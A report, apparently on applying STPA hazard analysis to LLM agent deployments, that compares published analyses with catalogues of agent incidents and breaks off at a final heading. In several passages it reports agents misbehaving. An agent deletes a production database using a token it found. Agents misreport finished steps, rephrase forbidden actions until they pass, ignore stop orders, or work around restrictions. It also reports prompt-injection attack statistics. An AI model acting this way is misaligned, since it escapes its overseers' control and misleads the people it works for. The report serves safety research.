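# Checking STPA analyses of LLM agent deployments against observed agent failures

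## What STPA produces and why agent failures can test it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before any accident, how a system could cause harm. An analyst lists the unwanted outcomes, draws a model of who or what controls each part of the system, and then checks when each command in that model could do damage. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists aviation, cars, rail and defence among the industries that use it. Since 2025, a few papers, including this one, have applied STPA to language models that act on the world through software tools.

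STPA treats safety as a problem of control more than of broken parts. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on the method illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs reported touchdown. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded, which engineers knew to expect but had left out of the software requirements. The software interpreted one of those signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the planet. Older methods such as fault tree analysis look for component failures and the chains of events that follow from them, so they find little in an accident like this, where no component failed.

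An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is an action on something outside the model, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a database query or an email. The result of each call comes back to the model as text, and the model picks the next call. What the agent can do also depends on its credentials, which are the passwords and access tokens that give its tools access to other systems, and on instructions from the people who run and use it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported agent failures, treats them as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. In principle, STPA is meant to find failures of this kind.

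### The four steps, on a small example

In an invented example, the only engineer at an online shop uses a coding agent to move customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent's only tool is a shell, and she has told it to rehearse the move on a test database first.

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the stakeholders find unacceptable. For the shop, these could be the permanent loss of customer records and a day without sales. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components, or causes such as "human error", at this point. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This example needs only one hazard, which is that the live shop runs on an incomplete set of customer records.

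That state does not have to lead to a loss, because the hosting company may have a backup. But the engineer does not control those backups, so the analyst leaves them outside the system boundary (the line between what the analysis models and what it treats as environment) and assumes the worst about them. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing this boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint that the rest of the design must enforce: the live shop must always run on a complete set of records.

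The second step is to model the control structure. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), an exercise on software outages, has workshop participants look for four elements in a description of a system: controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. A controller issues control actions, or commands, to reach a goal. The controlled process is whatever those commands act on, and feedback is the information that comes back from it. Every controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the controlled process, and a way of choosing commands based on those beliefs. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind, as when the lander's software "believed" that the craft was on the ground. For an LLM agent, the nearest equivalent is probably whatever its context and training lead it to treat as true about the database.

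In the shop, the engineer is at the top of the control structure. She gives the agent its task and instructions, approves or refuses a command when the agent asks, and can stop the run. She receives the agent's messages and a log of its commands. The agent sends shell commands to the shop's two databases, test and live, and receives their printed output as text. So the agent is both a controlled process, under the engineer, and the controller of the databases. Leveson and Thomas stress that a command in the structure means only that a controller has some way to send it, not that it will be obeyed. That is a good starting assumption for a language model, which receives its instructions as text and may or may not follow them.

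In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a given context. They come in four types. Each entry below leads to the shop's one hazard.

| Type | Unsafe control action in the example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The engineer does not stop the run while the agent is deleting live records. |
| Given when it does harm | The agent sends the command to delete the old table during the rehearsal, while the shell points at the live database. |
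| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old live table before the copy into the new one has finished. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops copying live records before the last one has crossed. |

The context is the most important part of these entries. The engineer asked the agent to delete the old table, and doing so is dangerous only in some circumstances, which a row reading "the agent deletes a table" would leave out. The context also has to describe the actual conditions. The correct wording is "while the shell points at the live database" rather than "when the agent wrongly takes the database for the test copy", because a mistaken belief is a cause, and STPA identifies causes in a later step.

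An existing safeguard is not a reason to remove an entry either. The shop's approval prompt might well catch the deletion during the rehearsal, but the entry stays in because STPA is a worst-case method.

The last step of STPA identifies loss scenarios, which explain what causes an unsafe control action or why a correct control action has no effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts these scenarios into four classes by which part of the control loop goes wrong.

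The agent may delete the old table during the rehearsal because it makes an unsafe decision despite correct feedback. For example, the output of its previous command clearly names the live database, but the task description mentions cleaning up the old table, and the agent sends the deletion anyway. The feedback may also be wrong. For example, someone labelled the live connection "test" in a settings file, so every check the agent runs returns "test".

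Now suppose the engineer notices and presses stop. Her action may not be carried out, because her connection has dropped and the signal never reaches the agent. Or the signal may arrive but the controlled process does not respond, because the software around the model reads new messages only after the current command ends. In both cases the records are lost even though the engineer acted correctly, so an analyst who looked only for bad decisions on her part would miss both causes.

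Some scenarios can be sorted in more than one way. When an agent receives a stop order and carries on, it is an unresponsive process in the engineer's control loop, but it is also a controller making a bad decision in its own loop. The analyst may record the scenario under either loop, so anyone searching the analysis for it has to check both.

### How complete the list can be

Thomas combines each of the four classes with each of the four types of unsafe control action, which gives sixteen templates for every control action. The shop has four control actions (instruct, approve or refuse, stop, run a command), so its analyst has up to 64 templates to consider, and more if "run a command" is split into copying, deleting and so on. Some templates will be empty because, for example, duration doesn't apply to a command that finishes instantly.

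This thoroughness is a large part of the method's appeal, and Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That claim covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe. It doesn't guarantee that the analyst has listed every command or every controller. In the shop, the control structure includes nobody who issues credentials. If an access token on the engineer's machine lets the agent reach the live database during a rehearsal, somebody granted that access, but the analysis has no row for the mistake because that person isn't in the model.

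*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) shows that the hazards STPA finds depend heavily on which people and components are modelled as controllers. It applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps people write hazard analyses. Such tools are normally left out of the analysis, which covers a product such as an aircraft or an infusion pump. With the language model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer included as controllers, the same four types of unsafe control action revealed hazards that a conventional analysis never raises, such as a model call that nobody logs or a report emailed while validation errors are still unresolved.

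Loss scenarios can have gaps for a different reason. The templates tell an analyst where to look, but Thomas notes that explaining why a scenario would happen often requires people who know the system well. He lists uses of his four classes in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every one revealed scenarios and causes that had previously been overlooked. He is promoting his own procedure, so his report deserves somewhat less weight. If he is right, though, STPA as people practised it before had been leaving causes out.

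Two competent analysts can also disagree. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a coding agent inside an AI developer, and write that others working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods. That defence is fair, because a written control structure at least lets a critic see which judgements the analyst made. But since analyses vary, the claim that "STPA covers this" is rarely meaningful unless it refers to a particular analysis.

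### An analysis as a list of predictions

A finished analysis can be read as a long list of modest predictions. Each prediction is roughly that a particular controller could give a particular command in a particular context, for a particular reason, and that a hazard would follow. Failure reports can be used to test these predictions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a typical failure. In April 2026, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a staging task (work on a rehearsal copy of a system), found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database. Someone with an STPA analysis of a similar deployment can check whether it includes the agent as a controller, a deletion in the wrong context, and a scenario involving a token that the agent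 was never meant to use.

An observed failure that matches none of the scenarios in an STPA analysis is direct evidence that the analysis was incomplete, but a predicted scenario that never occurs proves very little, since it may be rare, or someone may have read the analysis and fixed the problem. An analyst could pass this test by writing predictions as vague as "the agent causes harm", which match almost any failure, so the comparison needs rules about how specific a match must be.

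Completeness matters most to people who build safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops one for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Below that, the case records supporting claims, evidence, and "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail. The RobotCorp case is unfinished and argues only that the top claim could be supported once the company has put its controls in place and gathered the evidence. In the finished case, a missed hazard would be an unrecorded defeater, and with a limit of 1 in 10,000, even a small unaccounted risk could make the top claim false.

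Mylius argues that a safety case can't provide high assurance without a systematic method of identifying hazards. That seems right, but such a method isn't enough, because an analyst can be systematic and still leave the person who issues credentials out of the analysis.

Some evidence from fields other than LLM agents suggests that STPA predicts well. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of hazard analysis methods, the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. A blind trial is the right test, but the handbook gives no details beyond a pointer to workshop presentations, and the claim comes from people who teach the method. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is also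 encouraging, though it is a counterfactual estimate.

There is even less evidence for agents. Carlucci and colleagues state that, without operational data, they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they recommend that future work test this. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It examines nine reported agent incidents to determine which promises in its insurance scheme could have applied, what evidence each would have required, and which failures fall outside the scheme. This procedure is close to the one needed here, but it checks incidents against insurance promises rather than a hazard analysis. Searches of the research literature and the wider web found no published study that compares STPA analyses of agent deployments with recorded agent failures. The verdicts in the following sections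 are therefore this report's own, and each includes its reasoning so that readers can see where they disagree.

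## What the published analyses predict

Four papers have applied all or part of STPA to a deployment of an LLM agent. The earliest, by Mylius (June 2025), works through one of 18 hazards for a research agent inside an AI company and places the internet outside the system boundary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find causes and applies them to an agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the users of a calendar agent value and ends with a formal model of what the agent may do. The fullest analysis, by Carlucci and colleagues, covers a coding agent that works inside an AI developer.

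| | Barrett and colleagues | Doshi and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| System | Agent that flags bomb threats in chat messages | Agent that resolves clashes in a calendar | Coding agent that a company's own engineers use |
| Boundary | The agent, the staff who act on its flags and the staff who oversee it | None stated; in effect the agent, its tools and the people on the calendar | The company |
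| Controllers | Human overseers | No control structure | Engineer, safety and security team, agent |
| Losses | One | Two, as examples | Six, all the company's own |
| Hazards | One | Examples of harmful behaviour, no list | Eight |
| Unsafe control actions | Four, all by the overseers | No table | 22 |
| Causes | A dozen or so example scenarios | None worked out | About 250 scenarios, grouped into 35 types |

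An analysis can only predict failures that come after it. The PocketOS deletion happened in April 2026, two months before Carlucci and colleagues published. They also built their model partly from company documents that already described agents misbehaving. One is the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which records actions with significant consequences that Mythos Preview took despite specific warnings. Carlucci and colleagues treat those cases as evidence that human review doesn't work equally well everywhere. A match between their analysis and a failure from early 2026 therefore shows that their list can accommodate known kinds of problem, which is weaker evidence for the analysis than a correct prediction would be.

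### A company with a coding agent inside it

Carlucci and colleagues model a generic AI developer based on safety frameworks, system cards, laws and companies' accounts of how they monitor their own agents. They study loss of control, by which they mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

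The analysis examines what can still go wrong at a modeled company that already has safeguards. People normally review the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and they usually have to approve any command that isn't on a permitted list. Some agents run in sandboxes (restricted computing environments). Automated monitors watch the agents' sessions, and a small team closely reviews a minority of them.

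Its control structure has three controllers and seven control actions. The engineer can kill the running agent, send it chat commands and change its permissions. A safety and security team can also kill the agent, or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. The agent is the third controller, and it writes code and runs shell commands. The company's codebase is the final controlled process.

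For an agent with a shell, that last choice leaves a lot out. A shell can act on anything the machine and its credentials can reach, which may include databases, cloud accounts and other companies' services. In the invented shop, the databases were the controlled process and the code hardly mattered. One of the six losses mentions internal infrastructure, so Carlucci and colleagues clearly had more than source code in mind, but their control structure has no separate place for a database or a backup.

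The model also leaves out some people. It assumes that somebody approves unusual commands and that somebody reviews code, yet "approve" is not one of the seven control actions. Carlucci and colleagues explain that they fold lower-level mechanisms into larger control loops because a full model would be too dense to read. That is sensible for an exploratory paper, but it means the analysis has no row for a tired engineer who approves a destructive command.

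The six losses are:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity with regard to the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over internal infrastructure or the codebase

All of these losses are the developer's. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited the analysis this way because they regard society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and think that mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse. If the company's agent broke into a stranger's server and wiped it, the lawsuit and bad press would therefore count as losses, but the stranger's data would not.

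The hazards, in short form, are these.

| Hazard | System state |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more technical permissions than its task requires. |
| H-2 | The agent's output goes into use without an effective independent check. |
| H-3 | Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a human. |
| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. |
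| H-5 | The agent has a problem to solve that lies beyond its validated range. |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. |
| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that serve to judge it. |
| H-8 | Dependencies in the deployment prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. |

The eight hazards in this table describe the company's oversight. None describes the state of its records, as the shop's hazard did, so nothing here corresponds to "the company is running on incomplete data". Hazards about oversight are easy to match to incidents. Almost any agent with a credential has some permission that its current task doesn't need, and almost any agent works faster than the people watching it, so H-1 and H-6 will apply to a great many incidents without explaining much about them.

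The constraints derived from the hazards are more concrete. Carlucci and colleagues write three for each hazard, 24 in all: one to prevent the hazardous state, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover if losses have already occurred. For H-1, the company must limit the agent's permissions to the minimum the current task needs and revoke any excess before the agent can use it. If the agent has already used it, the company must undo the changes, which includes revoking any credentials the agent derived, removing accounts it created and restoring the old settings.

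### What the agent itself might do wrong

Sixteen of the 22 unsafe control actions are the engineer's or the safety team's, and the other six are the agent's. Typical examples from the first group are killing an agent that is working normally and sending a correction after the agent has finished the job badly.

| Agent's action | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Not given | It writes no code although the engineer has given it a valid task. | H-4, H-5 |
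| Write code | Given | The code it writes does harm, for example through a security hole or a hidden way in. | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-5, H-7 |
| Write code | Too early | It starts before it has the complete task specification. | H-2, H-5 |
| Write code | Too late | It carries on after the engineer has cancelled the task or told it to stop. | H-2, H-6, H-8 |
| Run shell commands | Not given | It doesn't run commands that the task needs. | H-4, H-5 |
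| Run shell commands | Given | It runs commands that go beyond the scope of its task. | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-6, H-8 |
| Run shell commands | Too early or too late | (empty) | |

Only one row in the analysis deals with harmful shell commands, and it covers only commands that exceed the scope of the task. The row is still broad, because reading a secret file, deleting a storage volume and logging in to another company's server can all exceed that scope. But it doesn't cover commands that do damage while staying within the task. For example, the engineer asked the shop's agent to delete the old live table, and the agent would do damage if it deleted the table before the copy had finished.

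That mistake belongs in the timing cell for shell commands, which is empty. Carlucci and colleagues also have no row for an agent that keeps running commands after the engineer tells it to stop, though they have one for an agent that keeps writing code. The missing case seems worse, because a shell command takes effect at once, while bad code usually has to get past a reviewer before it does any damage.

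The table has a dash in the cell and no explanation. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* would not have allowed this, because it requires the language model to give either an unsafe control action or a written explanation of why none applies for every combination of controller, control action and type. An analyst working by hand could follow the same rule with little extra work, and a critic could then tell whether the analyst had left a cell empty on purpose or overlooked it.

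The duration column is empty for all seven control actions. This is reasonable for killing an agent, which is instantaneous. It is less clearly right for permissions, because temporary access that lasts too long is a familiar problem. However, another row covers much of that problem, since it describes the engineer failing to change the permissions of an agent that has more than it needs.

Doshi and colleagues analyze a much smaller system and make much more exact predictions. Their calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. They chose an agent with a single job because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

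In one published example, a user adds an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. This happens without an attack on the system, and with every tool working as intended.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the opening steps of STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt news, so a late notice is also a loss. They derive two requirements from these losses. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees when it changes an event.

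Each requirement then becomes a rule that software can check. The privacy rule treats all details of an event as private from people who aren't attending it, and anything the agent infers from those details is at least as restricted. The notification rule requires that one email to every attendee directly follow each change to an event. This second rule constrains the order of tool calls, and the coding-agent analysis has no such rule for shell commands.

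Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call. It could block some sequences of calls, require others, allow harmless ones and prompt the user about the rest. The software needs information about which data is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose an addition to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool would have to carry labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output.

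The rules were tested in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outgoing email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people.

Within the model, this is stronger evidence than any row in an ordinary STPA table. But it depends on correct labels, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. It also covers only the losses that someone turned into a rule. The paper mentions that the agent could overwrite or delete critical events, but neither rule addresses this. For example, an agent that deleted an important meeting and promptly sent every attendee a tactful email about it would satisfy both rules.

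### Why it would happen

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to write loss scenarios for every unsafe control action, following Thomas's four classes. This gave them about 250 scenarios, which they checked and found too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure. A separate instance of the model then grouped them into general types. The text gives approximately 30 types, but the table contains 35. Ten are bad decisions despite correct feedback, nine are problems with feedback, seven are commands that don't reach the controlled process, and nine are cases where the process responds unexpectedly.

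The paper's worked example is a safety team that kills the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may see the problem but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. Either can happen without any component failing. Where the public documents behind the model give a figure, a human looks at a flagged session roughly 30 minutes after it ends, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time.

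The table links each type of scenario to particular unsafe control actions, so it is possible to count how much attention each one received. Thirteen of the 35 types are relevant to something the agent does, and only three to shell commands. For commands that exceed the scope of the task, the table offers two causes:

- The agent's idea of the task is broader or narrower than the one its user had in mind.
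- The agent acts on information that was accurate where it came from but doesn't apply to the current situation.

Another scenario type describes an agent that meets a restriction and works around it, possibly defeating a safety control. The table links this type to an agent that doesn't run a necessary command and to an engineer who changes permissions unnecessarily, but not to an out-of-scope command, which it would naturally explain. Anyone checking a failure against this analysis would therefore miss the scenario if they looked only in the row for out-of-scope commands.

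The analyses cover human failures in more detail. They give five types of cause for an engineer's failure to reduce excessive permissions. Reducing them may have personal or organisational drawbacks. The engineer's usual screen may not show the excess, or may show out-of-date information. Another process may block the change. Or the engineer may change the policy while the agent keeps its old access through a stored credential. The types of cause for failed attempts to stop an agent include a shutdown that only works if the agent cooperates, and background processes that keep running after the agent itself has stopped.

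The analysis includes a scenario in which a human's stop order goes to the wrong instance of the agent, but none in which the agent sends a command to the wrong database. The nearest entry is a general one about information from another context. The analysis seems to be mainly about how people could fail to oversee an agent, and much less about how the agent could fail as a controller of other systems. That fits a paper on loss of control, but many agent failures begin with the agent's own command.

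Barrett and colleagues go further in the same direction. Their basic model is a single loop with a human controller, a means of acting on the system, a controlled process that contains the AI, and a feedback channel. They consider how an advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail, and list about two dozen prompts in a table that links effects to causes. One row, for example, links a control action that nobody provides to an organisation that values the AI too much to restrict it. An analyst with a similar loop would use the table as a checklist during the last step of STPA.

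In the trial, the agency's agent reads the conversations of suspected terrorists and tells a human officer when it detects a bomb threat. Overseers examine samples of what the agent flagged and what it didn't, and can change its instructions or its sensitivity to certain words. The only loss analysed is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the only hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. All four unsafe control actions involve the overseers, who may fail to withdraw or modify an inadequate agent, act too late, update it unnecessarily, or put it back into service mistakenly believing it is safe.

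Several scenarios are ordinary. In one, the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. In another, they add a keyword and the agent's accuracy drops unexpectedly. In a third, they decide on a change, but testing and approval delay it while the suspects switch to new code words.

In one scenario, the overseers order the agent always to flag a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce more false alarms than the staff could handle, so it stops flagging the term. When the overseers find out, they may force it to flag the term anyway, which would make a missed threat more likely. In another scenario, developers trained the agent to value privacy highly, and it puts privacy ahead of its instruction to flag. In both scenarios, which date from before 2026, the agent receives a clear order and doesn't follow it.

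The prompts have a narrow scope, however. Barrett and colleagues leave several topics for later work: systems with multiple AI agents, management and regulation above the immediate overseers, malicious people, and every stage of the system's life except operation. They also exclude systems in which an AI is the controller. The prompts can therefore help explain why a coding agent ignored its engineer, but they don't cover what the agent then did to a database.

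An older paper, *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025), covers causes inside the agent more fully, although it isn't an STPA analysis. It compares agents' weaknesses with twelve standard causes of human error from safety engineering. It likens fatigue to an agent having too much text to process, which can make it lose track of earlier safety instructions. Lack of knowledge includes cases where a tool's name hides what it does, such as a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The paper also describes an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task but reports completing all five, and an agent that correctly rejects a forbidden action but keeps rephrasing it until one version seems acceptable.

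Bellay and colleagues list STPA as a keyword but do not identify any losses, control structure or unsafe control actions. They do not tie the causes they give to a particular command in a particular context, so these causes are hints for an analyst more than predictions. The forgotten instruction is still a useful hint. Carlucci and colleagues note in their background material that agents sometimes summarise their own context during a session and lose information by doing so, but none of their 35 types describes an instruction lost in this way.

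### What STECA and FRAM add

Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same company. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist mainly as a description. The analyst takes a document about how the system should operate and looks for control loops with missing parts, responsibilities that nobody holds and controllers who don't coordinate. Since AI developers publish no such document, Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from published frameworks and laws. They then looked for evidence on whether each requirement held in practice. Where they found too little, they recorded the missing information as something companies should disclose.

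This model is much more detailed than the STPA one. It has 15 controllers rather than three, and it includes the person who approves unusual commands and the person who reviews code. It produced about 50 findings, most of which fall into three patterns.

Four important tasks have no named owner in the public documents: maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents also describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes without identifying who writes the rules that these safeguards enforce. One executive can authorise internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody has the matching power to withdraw it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that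 companies may well have people in all these roles and simply not mention them.

In the shop, the missing controller was the person who issues credentials. The paper's STECA finds much the same gap here, since it records that the access policy has no visible owner. Its STPA includes only an engineer who can change the agent's permissions. If an agent did damage with access it had kept for years because nobody was responsible for reviewing it, the warning would have come from the paper's STECA rather than its STPA.

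The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is based on a different idea, that a system can become dangerous even when everyone does their job acceptably. Analysts describe work as a set of activities that each vary a little from day to day, then look for ways the variations can combine. Carlucci and colleagues model six activities: developing software with the agent, generating and running code, merging code into the codebase, monitoring, providing infrastructure, and setting policies and permissions. They find four patterns.

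The first prediction is slow drift. Policies and permissions affect every other activity, so all the safeguards weaken together when managers grant exceptions, remove alerts that never fire, and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each change is reasonable by itself, but eventually a problem that one safeguard would once have caught can get past all of them.

Upgrading the agent to a new model can cause the same mismatch immediately, because the monitoring still reflects the old model's behaviour. In another pattern, the agent reads the codebase for context before each task. As its own code and tests accumulate there, its habits become the standard that both people and tests apply to its next piece of work. In the last pattern, reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code and tend to check whether the two match, when they should be judging the code independently.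 This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

FRAM didn't fit the subject perfectly because it normally assumes that people vary more than technology does. Carlucci and colleagues therefore had to treat the agent as varying as much as a person, but at machine speed. FRAM also relies on observing real work, and they had only documents. They dropped two further patterns, one because the company's safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

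Failure reports are a poor test of most of these patterns. A report usually covers the hours around an incident, whereas drift takes weeks or months. The traces of drift are in old permission requests and changes to alert settings, which few companies publish. The model upgrade is an exception because it happens on a specific date. If a company reported a run of failures shortly after switching models, that would be decent evidence for the pattern.

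### Analyses of language-model software that isn't an agent

People were applying STPA to software with language models before any of these papers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024) is a talk on the subject. The university's later slides, *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), cover the security version of the method. They report a complaint that red teamers, who test a system by attacking it, focus on the model in generative AI when they should attack the whole system, and rarely connect their findings to real harm.

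The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is closer to an agent, since it generates text and can send reports by email, but it follows a fixed series of steps rather than choosing its own actions. The analysis has five controllers and six control actions. One control action is taking in a system description written by somebody else, and one hazard is that an attacker has altered that description to steer the result. The resulting safety principles include one on handling untrusted input.

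This hazard is at least as relevant to agents, which read web pages, emails and files that anyone might have written. Doshi and colleagues discuss such attacks, and their privacy rule would block some of the leaks an attacker might want. But none of the 22 unsafe control actions and 35 scenario types for the coding agent mentions an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads.

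## How to assemble a fair record of agent failures

How much that omission matters depends on which failures the analysis is checked against. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts 199 publicly reported agent incidents by the kind of evidence behind them. In 89 cases, researchers had demonstrated an attack on a shipped product, and 76 of those attacks used planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in the wild, and only two of those involved prompt injection. Omitting planted instructions from an analysis would therefore leave out most of the demonstrated attacks but very few of the incidents that caused harm in the wild.

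### Who reports failures

Journalists mostly write about failures that are severe or strange. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew the cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* from two public repositories that rely on media reports, and they warn that this record may contain too many severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories. Failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear in it.

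Security researchers publish because finding flaws is their job, and one productive researcher can supply a large share of a catalogue's records. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action come from one research website, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

Companies also report their own agents' failures, but unevenly. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations, companies shared two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of those 24, which probably reflects differences in what companies publish more than differences in how their agents behave. METR chose its own 18 because they seemed the most interesting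 of a much larger number of cheating attempts, so they are reasonable illustrations of what agents can do but a poor sample of their usual behaviour.

Users' bug reports avoid some of these filters. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas that found 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Such reports can include accidents too small to make the news, but the study covers only coding tools and only failures that users reported.

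### Two collections and what they count

*The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. It found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a retrievable source and a quotation from it that establishes the event. A record can cover one deleted database or a whole malware campaign, so the totals don't measure how many people agents have harmed.

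Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm to a real party. The others described either a demonstration that harm was possible or an attempt that failed. The share involving realised harm varies greatly with how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
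| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The 24% is therefore not the chance that an agent will do harm, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without incident. It also depends on how many demonstrations the compilers happened to find, and it rose to 40% when they left out the ten largest sources.

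The compilers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products and that this conflict of interest is relevant to which cases they collected and how they labelled them. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choice, so the check is good for catching slips but less so for catching a shared bias.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched 3,754 records in the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, or "agent" or "bot" in the title. They then read the sources behind each candidate and removed candidates if there was no agent, if nothing had gone wrong, or if the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. This left 695 incidents.

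The two repositories overlap little. Between them they hold 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, and only six appear in both. Some of the rest may be in both under different titles, but the wider search also found few duplicates, 29 among 979 records. Anyone who samples from only one repository will miss most of what is in the other.

"Agent" also covers much more here than language models that make tool calls in a loop. The 695 incidents include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. and a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. In 453 of them, a person was involved at each contribution the system made. The collection is a good place to look for candidate incidents to compare with STPA analyses, but it isn't suitable as a sample without further selection.

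Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their search had missed anything important. They had sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure, such as "limited visibility" and "no effective repair". They then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. All 23 fitted an existing type, so they concluded that, although the search was incomplete, the list of types was saturated, meaning that further cases had stopped adding to it.

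If the same rate holds for all 2,775 records, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it was looking for. None of the 23 cases needed a new type, which is decent but limited evidence of saturation, because the same result could occur even if one in eight missed incidents needed one.

The types are also very broad. "Boundary violation" covers both an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked where to find cheap ones and an image tool that lightened a student's skin. A new incident can fit an existing type and still have a cause that no earlier incident had. Since an STPA analysis predicts causes, a sample can be missing causes worth testing even when its list of types is saturated.

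### Attackers, and why the collections disagree about them

Even among cases of realised harm, the share without an attacker varies widely between collections. It is 34 of 81 (42%) in *The Agent Incident Registry* and 62 of 72 (86%) in the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues.

Their inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. The rules include only cases where an action the agent chose caused the harm, exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Both sets of rules are defensible, but an STPA analysis that ignored attackers would miss the attack in more than half the cases in one sample and about one in seven in the other.

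A fair record should note for every case whether anyone was actually harmed and whether there was an attacker. Analysts can then report results for real losses separately from those for laboratory demonstrations, and readers who care only about security, or only about accidents, can pick out the relevant cases.

### What a report must contain

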